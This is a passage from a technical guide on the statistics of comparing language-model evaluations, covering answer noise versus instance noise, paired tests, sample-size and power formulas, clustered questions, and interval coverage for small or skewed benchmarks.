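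The raw curves pointed to the right run but could not show that its lead was real. The separate bootstrap was valid but too insensitive to detect a clear difference. The z-score of 3.5 comes from five consecutive checkpoints, which are slightly different models, so it applies to a stretch of training and not to one finished model. It also covers only these two runs, not the configurations behind them.

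### Instance noise and answer noise

Averaging over checkpoints helped so much because most of the remaining noise came from randomness in the models' answers, not from the choice of tasks. If two models each have a 70% chance of getting a question right, they are equally good at it, but when each answers once, one will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Pairing can't remove this noise, because the randomness in one model's answer is independent of the randomness in the other's.

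The variance of one model's result splits exactly into two parts. If p_i is the probability that the model gets question i right, then

- instance noise contributes the variance of the p_i across questions;
- answer noise contributes the average of p_i(1 − p_i).

A's instance noise and answer noise add up to 0.16 whatever the p_i are. The 0.16 is all instance noise if A always gets the same 80% of questions right and always fails the rest, and all answer noise if it has an 80% chance of getting each question right. One run on 1,000 questions looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires repeated answers to each question.

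The variance of a paired gap splits in the same way. Its instance noise is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' probabilities. Its answer noise is the sum of the two models' answer noises. Pairing reduces the instance noise because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer noise by K. Adding questions reduces both.

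Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to illustrate the combined effect for models that solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest gap that reaches the 5% threshold.

| Analysis | SD of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

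A model at 50% accuracy has a variance of 0.25 per question. Under the distribution of question difficulty that Wang found to fit his data, half of this is instance noise and half is answer noise. Without pairing, the gap between two such models has a variance of 0.5. Pairing removes most of the 0.25 from instances, and averaging removes most of the 0.25 from answers. The two middle rows are identical because using only one of these methods leaves the other half of the variance in place.

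Meta's Llama 3 report used the least sensitive of these methods. Its 95% intervals on HumanEval extend about 7 points either way, so two models need to be about 10 points apart to be told apart. Wang notes that many of the differences in the report are smaller than that.

Averaging several answers per instance helps more when answer noise is large relative to instance noise. Wang found that answer noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons between language models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the instance-noise SD was typically less than half the answer-noise SD. For the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. At that ratio, if the answer-noise SD is 1, the total SD is √(1 + 1/36), or 1.01, with one answer per instance and √(1/5 + 1/36), or 0.48, with five. The z-score should therefore roughly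 double, and it rose from 1.7 to 3.5.

### How many answers to collect

Miller suggests choosing K so that the answer noise, divided by K, is much smaller than the instance noise. In his example, the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and answer noise is twice as large as instance noise. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

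Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, apply this in a collection of more than 70 tests. They take 100 random questions, collect ten answers to each, estimate both kinds of noise and choose K from the result. This is a sensible pilot, but a pilot for comparing two models should use the differences between their scores. Pairing reduces the instance noise but not the answer noise, so it is worth collecting more answers per question than a pilot on one model would suggest. For Wang's two training runs, even 36 answers per task would only reduce the answer noise to the level of the instance noise.

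The spread of the pilot's five-answer averages across questions overstates the instance noise, because each average still contains a fifth of the variance from answer noise. In a test on MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that ignoring this gave a typical error of 70% in the estimated variance of the paired instance noise. Subtracting the leftover answer noise reduced the error to an acceptable level.

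Miller advises against removing answer noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. In his example of true-or-false questions with p_i spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every p_i becomes 0 or 1. The answer noise disappears, but the instance noise triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for one answer per question stays the same, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. If the p_i are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang also found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, with instance noise dominating at 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8.

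When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the developer can eliminate answer noise by scoring each question with the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

Averaging changes what the comparison measures. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, and the average is the right score for a user who asks once. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every problem given enough tries, while B will still solve only half.

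Averaging over enough answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If B is a tenth of a point better than A on every question, a test with enough answers will detect it, whether or not a tenth of a point matters in practice.

### Repeated runs on a frozen set

Some researchers measure noise by running the same evaluation several times and taking the SD of the totals. This captures answer noise but no instance noise, because the questions never change. Wang gives an extreme example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. The SD over repeated runs is zero, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse B's lead, because each score has an SD of 5 questions from one set to another. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, for basing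 its confidence intervals only on repeated runs.

*DecoyCount*'s noise floor of 1.93 points is of this kind, because it is based on a pooled SD of 0.70 from repeated runs on the same 1,586 images. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the plain questions, scored 43%, which gives a score SD of 1.24 points. If Wang's rule of thumb holds here, the SD of a paired gap between two single runs is also about 1.24 points, and the threshold should be 2.4 points instead of 1.93. Nearly two thirds of the gap's variance is answer noise, which the repeated runs do measure.

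The paper mostly compares averages of three runs, though, and applies the single-run threshold to them. Averaging reduces the answer noise, so the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 1.85 points. The published threshold is therefore about right for a typical pair of models, but only because it overstates answer noise and ignores instance noise, and these errors roughly cancel. For its main comparisons, the paper also reports McNemar tests, which include both kinds of noise.

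Using only the totals from repeated runs is also a wasteful way to measure answer noise. A developer who keeps the result for every question can estimate the variance of the answers on each question and average over questions. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and found that this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based only on the five totals. *DecoyCount* could have estimated each model's answer noise precisely this way, without more runs.

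In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools. They try to improve each agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and program code around the model. Their main benchmark consists of travel-planning tasks that a program scores between 0 and 1. They used 48 tasks for development and held back 72 others.

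The researchers ran each configuration four times on the same tasks. The standard deviation of single runs was typically 0.023. For the difference between two four-run averages, the usual formula gives a threshold of 1.96 × √2 × 0.023/√4 ≈ 0.032, and the researchers used 0.035.

The same configuration's score differed by up to 0.05 between nights, even though the software serving the model had not changed. On one machine, the unmodified model's score drifted by as much as 0.035 within seven hours. So a gap between Monday's run of A and Tuesday's run of B could exceed the noise floor even if A and B are identical. For comparison, the improved harness raised the score of a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 0.056 on the development tasks.

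The four repeats missed this drift because they all ran on the same night. More repeats that night would have made the problem worse by lowering the noise floor without capturing the drift. The researchers compared configurations on the same machine on the same night wherever they could, and marked the exceptions. Like testing both configurations on the same questions, this is a form of pairing, so anything that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between their scores.

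None of this measures instance noise either, and with 48 tasks it may be large. The same harness change raised the score by 0.056 on the development tasks and by 0.119 on the held-back tasks. Some of that difference may be drift, since one of the four scores came from two nights earlier. Tian and colleagues state that their noise calculation covers only measurement noise, and they rely on the 72 other tasks to show whether an improvement carries over.

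### When instance noise does not matter

If the developer cares only about these particular instances, as with a driving test whose questions are published, repeated runs measure the relevant uncertainty. If A and B each give the same answers on every run, the p-value of 0.20 from McNemar's test is irrelevant, because it allows for other questions that won't be asked. If their answers vary between runs, that variation is the only uncertainty, and enough repeats will average it out. *DecoyCount*'s repeats can therefore support a claim about its 1,586 images, but not one about counting in general.

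Instance noise can be too small to matter, even for a developer who wants to generalize. For Wang's two training runs, leaving it out would have understated the SD of a single-answer gap by only about 1%. But it was this small only because the runs were so closely related, and a developer has to estimate it from question-level results to confirm that. Its share of the variance also grows with the number of answers per task, and would reach half at 36 answers.

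## How many instances a small gap needs

Configuration B beat A by one point on 1,000 shared questions, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.20. A developer who wants to detect a one-point gap needs more questions, and can calculate how many before writing any of them. That number depends on the false-positive rate, the power, the size of the gap, and how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from question to question.

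### The formula

Let V be the variance of the per-question difference. Over n questions, the observed gap has an SD of √(V/n), and the 5% threshold is 1.96 times that.

If the true gap equals 1.96 SDs, the observed gap falls below that threshold half the time, so the test detects the difference only half the time. This can easily happen when the number of instances is chosen only to make the error bar no wider than the expected gap.

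For 80% power, the true gap has to be larger than the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 SDs below the mean. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 SDs. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × √(V/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap² ≈ 7.85 × V / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third to n. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and adds about half. Halving the gap has a much larger effect. It quadruples n, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

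*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* tested the formula on real answers from three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. It drew 1,000 resampled sets of the recommended size, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them. The same study also compares Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with 10,042 questions. The models are 0.46 points apart, which is barely significant (p = 0.049). If 0.46 points is the true gap, a new set of the same size would show a significant difference about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 20,000 questions.

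### Instances needed for a given gap

If the two configurations answer separate sets of questions, V for accuracies of 80% and 81% is 0.16 + 0.1539 = 0.3139, so each configuration needs 7.85 × 0.3139/0.01², or about 24,600 questions. If they answer the same questions, V is close to the disagreement rate. For A and B, V is 0.0499, so the developer needs about 3,900 questions.

The table gives the number of instances needed for a baseline of 80%, a false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power. The third column uses Wang's rule of thumb for two ordinary language models, whose results correlate at about 0.5.

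| True gap (points) | Separate sets, per configuration | Shared set, correlation 0.5 | Shared set, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99,500 | 49,800 | 15,700 |
| 1 | 24,600 | 12,300 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 970 |
| 5 | 900 | 450 | 160 |

Detecting a one-point gap with a separate question set for each model requires writing 49,200 questions in total, nearly 13 times as many as the shared set in the last column. For most pairs of models, sharing questions saves less than that. Across 40 pairs on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics* found that sharing questions cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15, close to the factor of two in the third column.

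The formula's 150 in the bottom right cell is slightly too low. If every disagreement favours the same model, the exact test's p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m for m disagreements, which is 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six. The test therefore needs at least six disagreements to find a significant difference. With 150 questions and 5% disagreement, there would be fewer than six almost a quarter of the time. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses this to show that on n shared tasks, no gap smaller than 6/n can be significant.

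When the evaluation set already exists, the same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable gap, 2.80 × √(V/n), which is the smallest true gap that the test detects with 80% power. For 1,000 questions and accuracies near 80%, this gap is about 5 points on separate sets and 2 points on a shared set with 5% disagreement. If B is truly one point better, the paired test on 1,000 questions has a 29% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 9% on separate sets.

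### Five checkpoints on 764 rows

*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes a family of models that choose among fixed options, for tasks such as routing support tickets. Five checkpoints of the largest model have accuracies between 0.859 and 0.866 on English test data. One test split has 764 rows, so the 95% margin on a single accuracy is about 2.5 points. On a split of that size, the best and worst checkpoints would differ by six correct answers, 662 against 656.

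To detect a true gap of 0.7 points between two such models with 80% power, a developer would need about 38,000 rows per model if each is evaluated on a separate set. If both are evaluated on the same rows and disagree on 5% of them, about 8,000 rows would be enough. The 5% is an assumption, since Imam does not publish the disagreement rate. At 10% the developer would need about 16,000 rows, and at 2% about 3,200, which is still four times the number available.

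Six rows is also the smallest gap that can reach significance. If the best and worst checkpoints disagreed on only those six rows, the p-value would be 0.03. One more disagreement in each direction would make the split 7 to 1 and raise the p-value to 0.07. Imam rightly reports the five scores only as a range, without claiming that one checkpoint is better.

A split of 764 rows is also too small for some of the report's larger comparisons. On the development split, which is that size, the largest model trails a competitor, Jev, by 2.5 points. Imam had only Jev's published score, so he could not pair the results, and an unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.19. Detecting a true gap of 2.5 points takes about 3,300 rows per model when each model is tested on a separate set.

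### Choosing the gap and estimating the disagreement

A developer who would not change anything over a 0.7-point gap doesn't need 8,000 rows. In *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, a paper on comparing optimization algorithms, Campelo and Takahashi (2018) ask experimenters to choose the smallest difference of practical importance before the experiment. They found that researchers in their field rarely, if ever, did so. The chosen difference determines how large the evaluation set must be. Choosing it in advance also keeps readers from mistaking a trivial but statistically significant difference on a very large set for an important one.

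The disagreement rate must be estimated from data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI programmers, recommends estimating the required number of questions from a pilot and then adding a margin. The margin is needed because pilots are small, so their estimates are imprecise. If A and B disagree on 10 of 200 pilot questions, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate is about 2.7% to 9%, and detecting a one-point gap could take from about 2,100 to 7,000 questions.

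After choosing n, the developer should collect all n results and test once. Adding questions and retesting until the p-value drops below 0.05 will eventually produce a significant result even for two equally good models. Sequential tests allow repeated checks, but they use a stricter threshold. For the leaderboard comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics*, on a set of 12,032 questions, using a sequential test roughly doubled the number of questions required.

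Some benchmark designers now choose their test size this way in advance. *Music I Care About* (2026), a test of how well models perceive music, used pilot results from six models to choose a size of 300 questions for a minimum detectable gap of 6 points. When it compared models on sets of that size, all gaps of 6 points or more were significant, and in practice so were gaps of 3.5 points or more. This roughly matches the formula, which puts the significance threshold at 70% (1.96/2.80) of the minimum detectable gap, or 4.2 points.

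### Several answers per question

Miller adapts the formula to repeated answers by splitting V into instance noise and answer noise:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / gap²

Here ω² is the instance noise of the paired difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' answer noises, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question from each model.

Miller's first example has no answer noise, because it scores each question by the probability that the model gives to the right option. With ω² = 1/9 and a gap of 3 points, the formula gives about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. But the value of 1/9 is an error. Miller describes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. Each has a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω², the variance of the difference, should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 =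 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third.

The numbers are invented, so the slip does little harm to the advice. The assumed 3-point gap limits the advice more. With the same ω², a 1-point gap needs nine times as many questions, about 8,700. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, with an answer noise of 1/6 each, even the 3-point gap needs about 3,900 questions.

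The second example uses that answer noise and a fixed set of 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, so ten answers give most of the possible improvement.

Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. The developer could reach the same 7.5 points with about 610 questions answered once, using less than a third of the computation. In general, for a fixed total of N = n × K answers per model, the variance of the gap is (K × ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/N, which is smallest at K = 1. Campelo and Takahashi cite the same result for optimization algorithms, where it is best to spend a fixed computing budget running each algorithm once on as many problems as possible. They add that single runs give very little information about how an algorithm behaves on any one problem.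 Repeated answers make sense when questions are scarce or expensive to write, as in many agent benchmarks.

### Related questions

The formula assumes that questions are independent. On DROP, where groups of questions share a passage, Miller's correction for this dependence roughly tripled the standard error. Because n grows with the square of the SD, a plan that ignored the shared passages would include only about a ninth of the questions needed.

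The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, Miller's correction raised the standard error by only 10%. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems translated into ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

When questions come in groups of roughly equal size, the developer multiplies n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation between results within a group. MGSM's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. If that held for other languages, translating the same 250 problems into a hundred languages would create 25,000 questions equivalent to only about 860 independent ones. Writing new problems would help far more than adding translations.

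When comparing two configurations, r should be the correlation of the per-question differences. This is often much lower than the correlation of the scores, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and the effect cancels in the difference. But a small r can still matter when groups are large. If the 3,900 questions used to compare A and B came in groups of five with r = 0.1, the design effect would be 1.4 and the developer would need about 5,500 questions.

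*Resolution Diagnostics* applied the rule to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, even the typical r of 0.001 nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, the number needed rose from 432 to 13,621 because their gap came mostly from a few subjects.

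Whether to apply this correction depends on the claim. DROP's passages represent other passages a model might be given, so resampling them makes sense. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects are a fixed list, and a new edition of the test would probably cover the same ones. A developer needs the 13,621 questions only to claim that the fourth-ranked model is better at exam questions in general, rather than just on this mix of subjects. For that broader claim, adding new subjects would help more than adding questions in the old ones.

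Some noise does not shrink with more questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. A grader may consistently favor one system's style, which shifts the scores in the same direction on every question. If this bias adds two points to that system's score, a million questions will give a precise estimate of a two-point gap between equally good systems. Only adding different graders averages the bias out.

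### Planning by simulation

The formula works when the score is an average and the gaps are roughly normally distributed. Scores that depend on a few rare events need more care, and some scores are not averages. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general method that needs only a way to simulate data. For two classifiers, it works as follows.

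1. Choose the statistical test, here McNemar's.
2. Assume a true gap and a disagreement rate. If the new model is 2 points better and the two agree on 90% of instances, then only the new model is right on 6% and only the old one on 4%.
3. Draw a fake test set of n instances with those probabilities, and run the test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of fake sets on which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

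Card and colleagues got a power of about 25% with 500 instances and nearly 80% with 2,000. The formula gives 29% and 81%. The simulation does not use the baseline accuracy.

The same simulations also covered translation quality, which researchers often measure by BLEU, a score of word overlap with a human translation, computed over a whole test set. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about a 75% chance of detecting a true one-point difference in BLEU. For human ratings of generated text, the simulation also has to include differences between raters. The most common design at a major 2019 conference used three raters and 100 items. Under typical variation, it could detect only large differences, of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

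The paper also computed the minimum detectable gap for test sets that were popular at the time, including GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Card and colleagues first estimated how often a new model would disagree with the current best one, using the predictions of ten strong models on GLUE. The last column gives the average improvement in papers claiming a new record or, for SQuAD 2.0, the average improvement on its leaderboard.

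| Test set | Instances | Best accuracy in May 2020 | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 |
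| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 | 2.23 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed improvement was well below the smallest gap that could be reliably detected. The researchers suggested retiring MRPC and SST-2 for comparing the best models. The formula reproduces these entries. For MRPC, for example, the predicted disagreement rate is about 5.8%, and 2.80 × √(0.058/1,725) is 1.62 points. SST-2 can be used to detect smaller gaps than the larger RTE because models at 97% accuracy disagree less often.

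Disagreement rates also carried over well from validation data to test data. On SQuAD 2.0, 19 of 143 leaderboard submissions had at least 80% power to beat the previous best, judging by their validation results. Of those 19, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set.

### Agent benchmarks in 2026

GLUE's test sets are large compared with current agent benchmarks, where a single attempt can cost several dollars. Srinivasan and Menzies analysed seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. They simulated the minimum detectable gap from the agents' actual disagreements. It ranged from 6.6 points on USACO's 307 programming-contest problems to 30.2 points on TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks. On their main case, 48 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it was 20.7 points.

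The best agent on those 48 tasks cost $170.78 to run. An agent costing $34.16 solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On AssistantBench, which has 33 tasks, the smallest gap the test can detect, 6/n, is 18.2 points. The best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so the test could not have shown any of the 32 agent runs to be better than another.

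Larger sets would be expensive. Running 34 configurations on the 48 repair tasks cost about $5,400, or $3.30 per attempt. The 20.7-point figure implies that two agents typically disagree on about 30% of tasks. With that much disagreement, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 930 tasks, and running two agents on them would cost roughly $6,200. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough to detect a gap of about 7 points.

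### What the tools automate

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that does most of this arithmetic. It reads a table of results per question and returns paired tests and confidence intervals, including intervals computed by resampling whole groups of related questions. It also calculates how many questions a given gap needs, either by formula or by simulation. The formula assumes that each model answers a separate set of questions, so for A and B it would give about 24,600 questions instead of 3,900. The simulation has a setting for how strongly shared difficulty links the two models' results, which Chandrahas describes as a simplification.

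*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) provides sk-power, a library that simulates evaluations and estimates minimum detectable gaps. The llm-power package that accompanies *Resolution Diagnostics* uses the paired variance directly.

The main danger with older calculators is that they can give half the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics* considers models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results correlate at 0.30. Telling them apart takes 1,028 shared questions. A calculator that includes the variance of only one model gives 736, and multiplying this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives only 515. One can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% for separate question sets, which should give about 1,470 questions per model.

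No tool can choose the gap worth detecting. A plan for comparing configurations also has to settle the number of training runs separately.

### Significant gaps from small sets are too large

An evaluation set that is too small usually misses a real difference, and tends to exaggerate any difference it does detect. In the example with 500 instances, the true gap is 2 points and the models disagree on about 50 instances. The result is significant only if those 50 split at least 33 to 17, which is an observed gap of 3.2 points. A measured gap close to the true 2 points is therefore never significant.

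Card and colleagues calculate that significant results in this example overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a typical one would show a gap of nearly 4 points. With 2,000 instances the factor is 1.1. If researchers mainly publish significant results, the published gaps from small evaluation sets will be too large even when every calculation is correct.

When power is very low, a significant result can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose B is truly one point better than A, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The observed gap must then be about 3.5 points to be significant. The few significant results would exaggerate the size of the gap more than fourfold on average, and about one in fifteen would have A ahead.

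### Why the observed gap is the wrong input

The observed gap between A and B is one point, and the experiment has 29% power if the true gap is the same size. The data don't establish that it is, so power calculated from the observed gap after a disappointing result may not be the experiment's actual power.

Power computed from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value. A gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors always gives 50% power, and a smaller gap always gives less. Every non-significant result therefore appears to come from an underpowered experiment, even if the experiment was huge and the two models were identical.

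*Resolution Diagnostics* also puts observed gaps into the formula, but to calculate how large a set a gap of that size would need. It classed 11 of 40 pairs on one leaderboard and 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro as "unresolved". The 11 included all seven pairs within 2 points of each other and none with a gap above 5 points. The paper notes that, for a single pair, this calculation is the test statistic in another form. A pair counts as resolved when its gap is at least 2.80 SDs, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so the unresolved pairs are those that fail a stricter test than usual.

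The observed gap is most misleading when someone uses it to plan the next evaluation. If the 500-instance test above gives a significant gap of 4 points when the true gap is 2, putting 4 points into the formula gives a follow-up set of about 480 instances, which again has only about a one-in-four chance of finding the difference. A non-significant result may then lead someone to conclude that the first finding was false. The disagreement rate from the first test is a reasonable input, since selecting for significance distorts it far less. With 10% disagreement and a smallest worthwhile gap of 2 points, fixed in advance, the formula gives about 1,950 instances.

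## When scores are not normally distributed

The significance threshold of 1.96 SDs and the 2.80 SDs in the sample-size formula both assume a normal distribution. If a score or gap isn't normally distributed, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate may have a much higher one. The assumption is safe for configurations A and B, which score about 80% on 1,000 questions. It is less safe for very accurate models and small evaluation sets, and it can fail badly when a few rare instances strongly affect the score.

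### What has to be normal

The score, or the gap between A and B, must be close to normally distributed over many evaluation sets of the same size. The individual right-or-wrong results are never normal and don't need to be. A normality test such as Shapiro–Wilk would strongly reject normality for A's 1,000 zeros and ones, but that has no bearing on whether the comparison with B is valid.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the SD, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. For the score of a model with true accuracy p on n questions,

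skewness = (1 − 2p)/√(np(1−p))

For A the skewness is −0.05, which is negligible. The minus sign means that the longer tail is on the side of low scores. For a model that fails on 1% of questions, the skewness is −0.31 with 1,000 questions and −0.98 with 100. When failures are rare, np(1−p) is approximately the expected number of failures, so the skewness depends on that number and hardly at all on the number of questions. Ten expected failures give a skewness of about −0.3 whether the set has 1,000 questions or 10,000.

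A skewness of 0.3 does little harm by itself. The model with a 1% failure rate has between 4 and 16 failures on 96% of sets of 1,000, close to the 95% predicted by the normal curve. The harm comes from estimating the SD from the same set. If the model happens to fail only five times, its measured failure rate is 0.5%, and the estimated SD is also too small, at 0.22 points, so the 95% interval ends at 0.94%, just short of the true 1%. The interval lies entirely below the true failure rate on 6.6% of sets, those with five or fewer failures, and entirely above it on only 0.7%, so most of the misses make the model look better than it is.

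An interval's coverage is the share of repeated sets whose interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The table gives the exact coverage, computed from the binomial distribution, of the normal interval and the Wilson interval, an alternative described below.

| True accuracy | Normal, 100 questions | Wilson, 100 questions | Normal, 1,000 questions | Wilson, 1,000 questions |
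|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| 99% | 63% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

Much of the skewness cancels in the gap between two similar configurations' scores. If two models are equally accurate, the distribution of the gap is symmetric, however skewed each score is. For A and B, the skewness of the gap is only 0.02.

### The Bowyer simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small language-model evaluations to measure the coverage of several interval methods, meaning how often their intervals contained the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples, so any failure was not due to too few resamples.

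With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval had a coverage of 92.5%, so a test based on it would have a false-positive rate of 7.5% instead of 5%. Coverage was even lower with fewer questions. The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores as the interval, also covered too little, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage at every size. The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the table above shows that coverage varies widely with accuracy. At 100 questions, the normal interval has close to 95% coverage for a model with 80% accuracy but is nearly useless for one with 99%.

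Normal and bootstrap intervals fail most obviously when a model gets everything right. The estimated SD is then zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap interval does the same, because every resample contains only right answers. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a LangChain benchmark of 20 tasks, in which a model has to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals had no width and others extended past 100%. The same thing happened on a mathematics competition with 15 problems. For a model with 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

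In another simulation, the questions came in groups, such as questions about a shared passage. At small sample sizes, the normal interval contained the true value less often than intended, even with the correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the target coverage. That model had the same structure as the process that generated the data, an advantage it wouldn't have with real questions.

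A milder form of this objection applies to all the Bayesian results. The researchers computed their intervals by assuming, before seeing any data, that every accuracy is equally likely. They drew the simulated accuracies the same way, which guarantees correct average coverage. They therefore repeated the simulations with accuracies concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. With few questions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide, which is a safer error than being too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the number of questions grew.

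In comparisons of two models, the normal interval again contained the true difference too rarely at small sample sizes, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones. But the researchers drew the two models' accuracies independently, so these simulations mostly compared models with very different accuracies. When they set the accuracies equal and used the same questions for both models, the paired normal interval and the Bayesian interval had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the true gap widened. For a developer comparing two close configurations, the choice between these two methods therefore matters less than the main results suggest.

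### Failures that the set does not contain

Resampling can only draw from the results already in the set. If the set contains no failures, neither does any resample, and the bootstrap output won't show that anything is missing.

If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the bootstrap SD is zero. But an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would do the same with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a rate of 1% is just compatible with the result. In general, the highest failure rate f that would still produce n trials without a failure 5% of the time satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at the same standard takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If another agent failed three of the same 300 trials, the two agents would differ on only those three, and the exact test on them gives a p-value of 0.25.

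It gets worse when the rare event is also expensive. Suppose a new configuration of a customer-service agent saves $0.05 on every case but makes a mistake costing $100 in one case out of 1,000. The mistakes cost $0.10 per case on average, so the new configuration loses $0.05 per case overall. A developer compares the two configurations on 1,000 cases. What the developer sees depends on how many of the costly mistakes happen to occur:

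| Costly mistakes in the set | Share of sets | Measured change per case | Bootstrap SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +$0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −$0.05 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | −$0.15 | $0.14 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −$0.25 or worse | $0.17 or more |

In 37% of sets, the new configuration is better on every case and the bootstrap finds no variation. The harm is statistically significant only in sets with at least five mistakes, which make up fewer than 0.4% of sets. The central limit theorem applies because the variance is finite, but 1,000 cases are far too few to make the mean approximately normal. The skewness formula works for any binary event, and it gives a skewness of 1.0 for a one-in-1,000 event on 1,000 cases. Reducing the skewness to 0.3 would take 10,000 cases.

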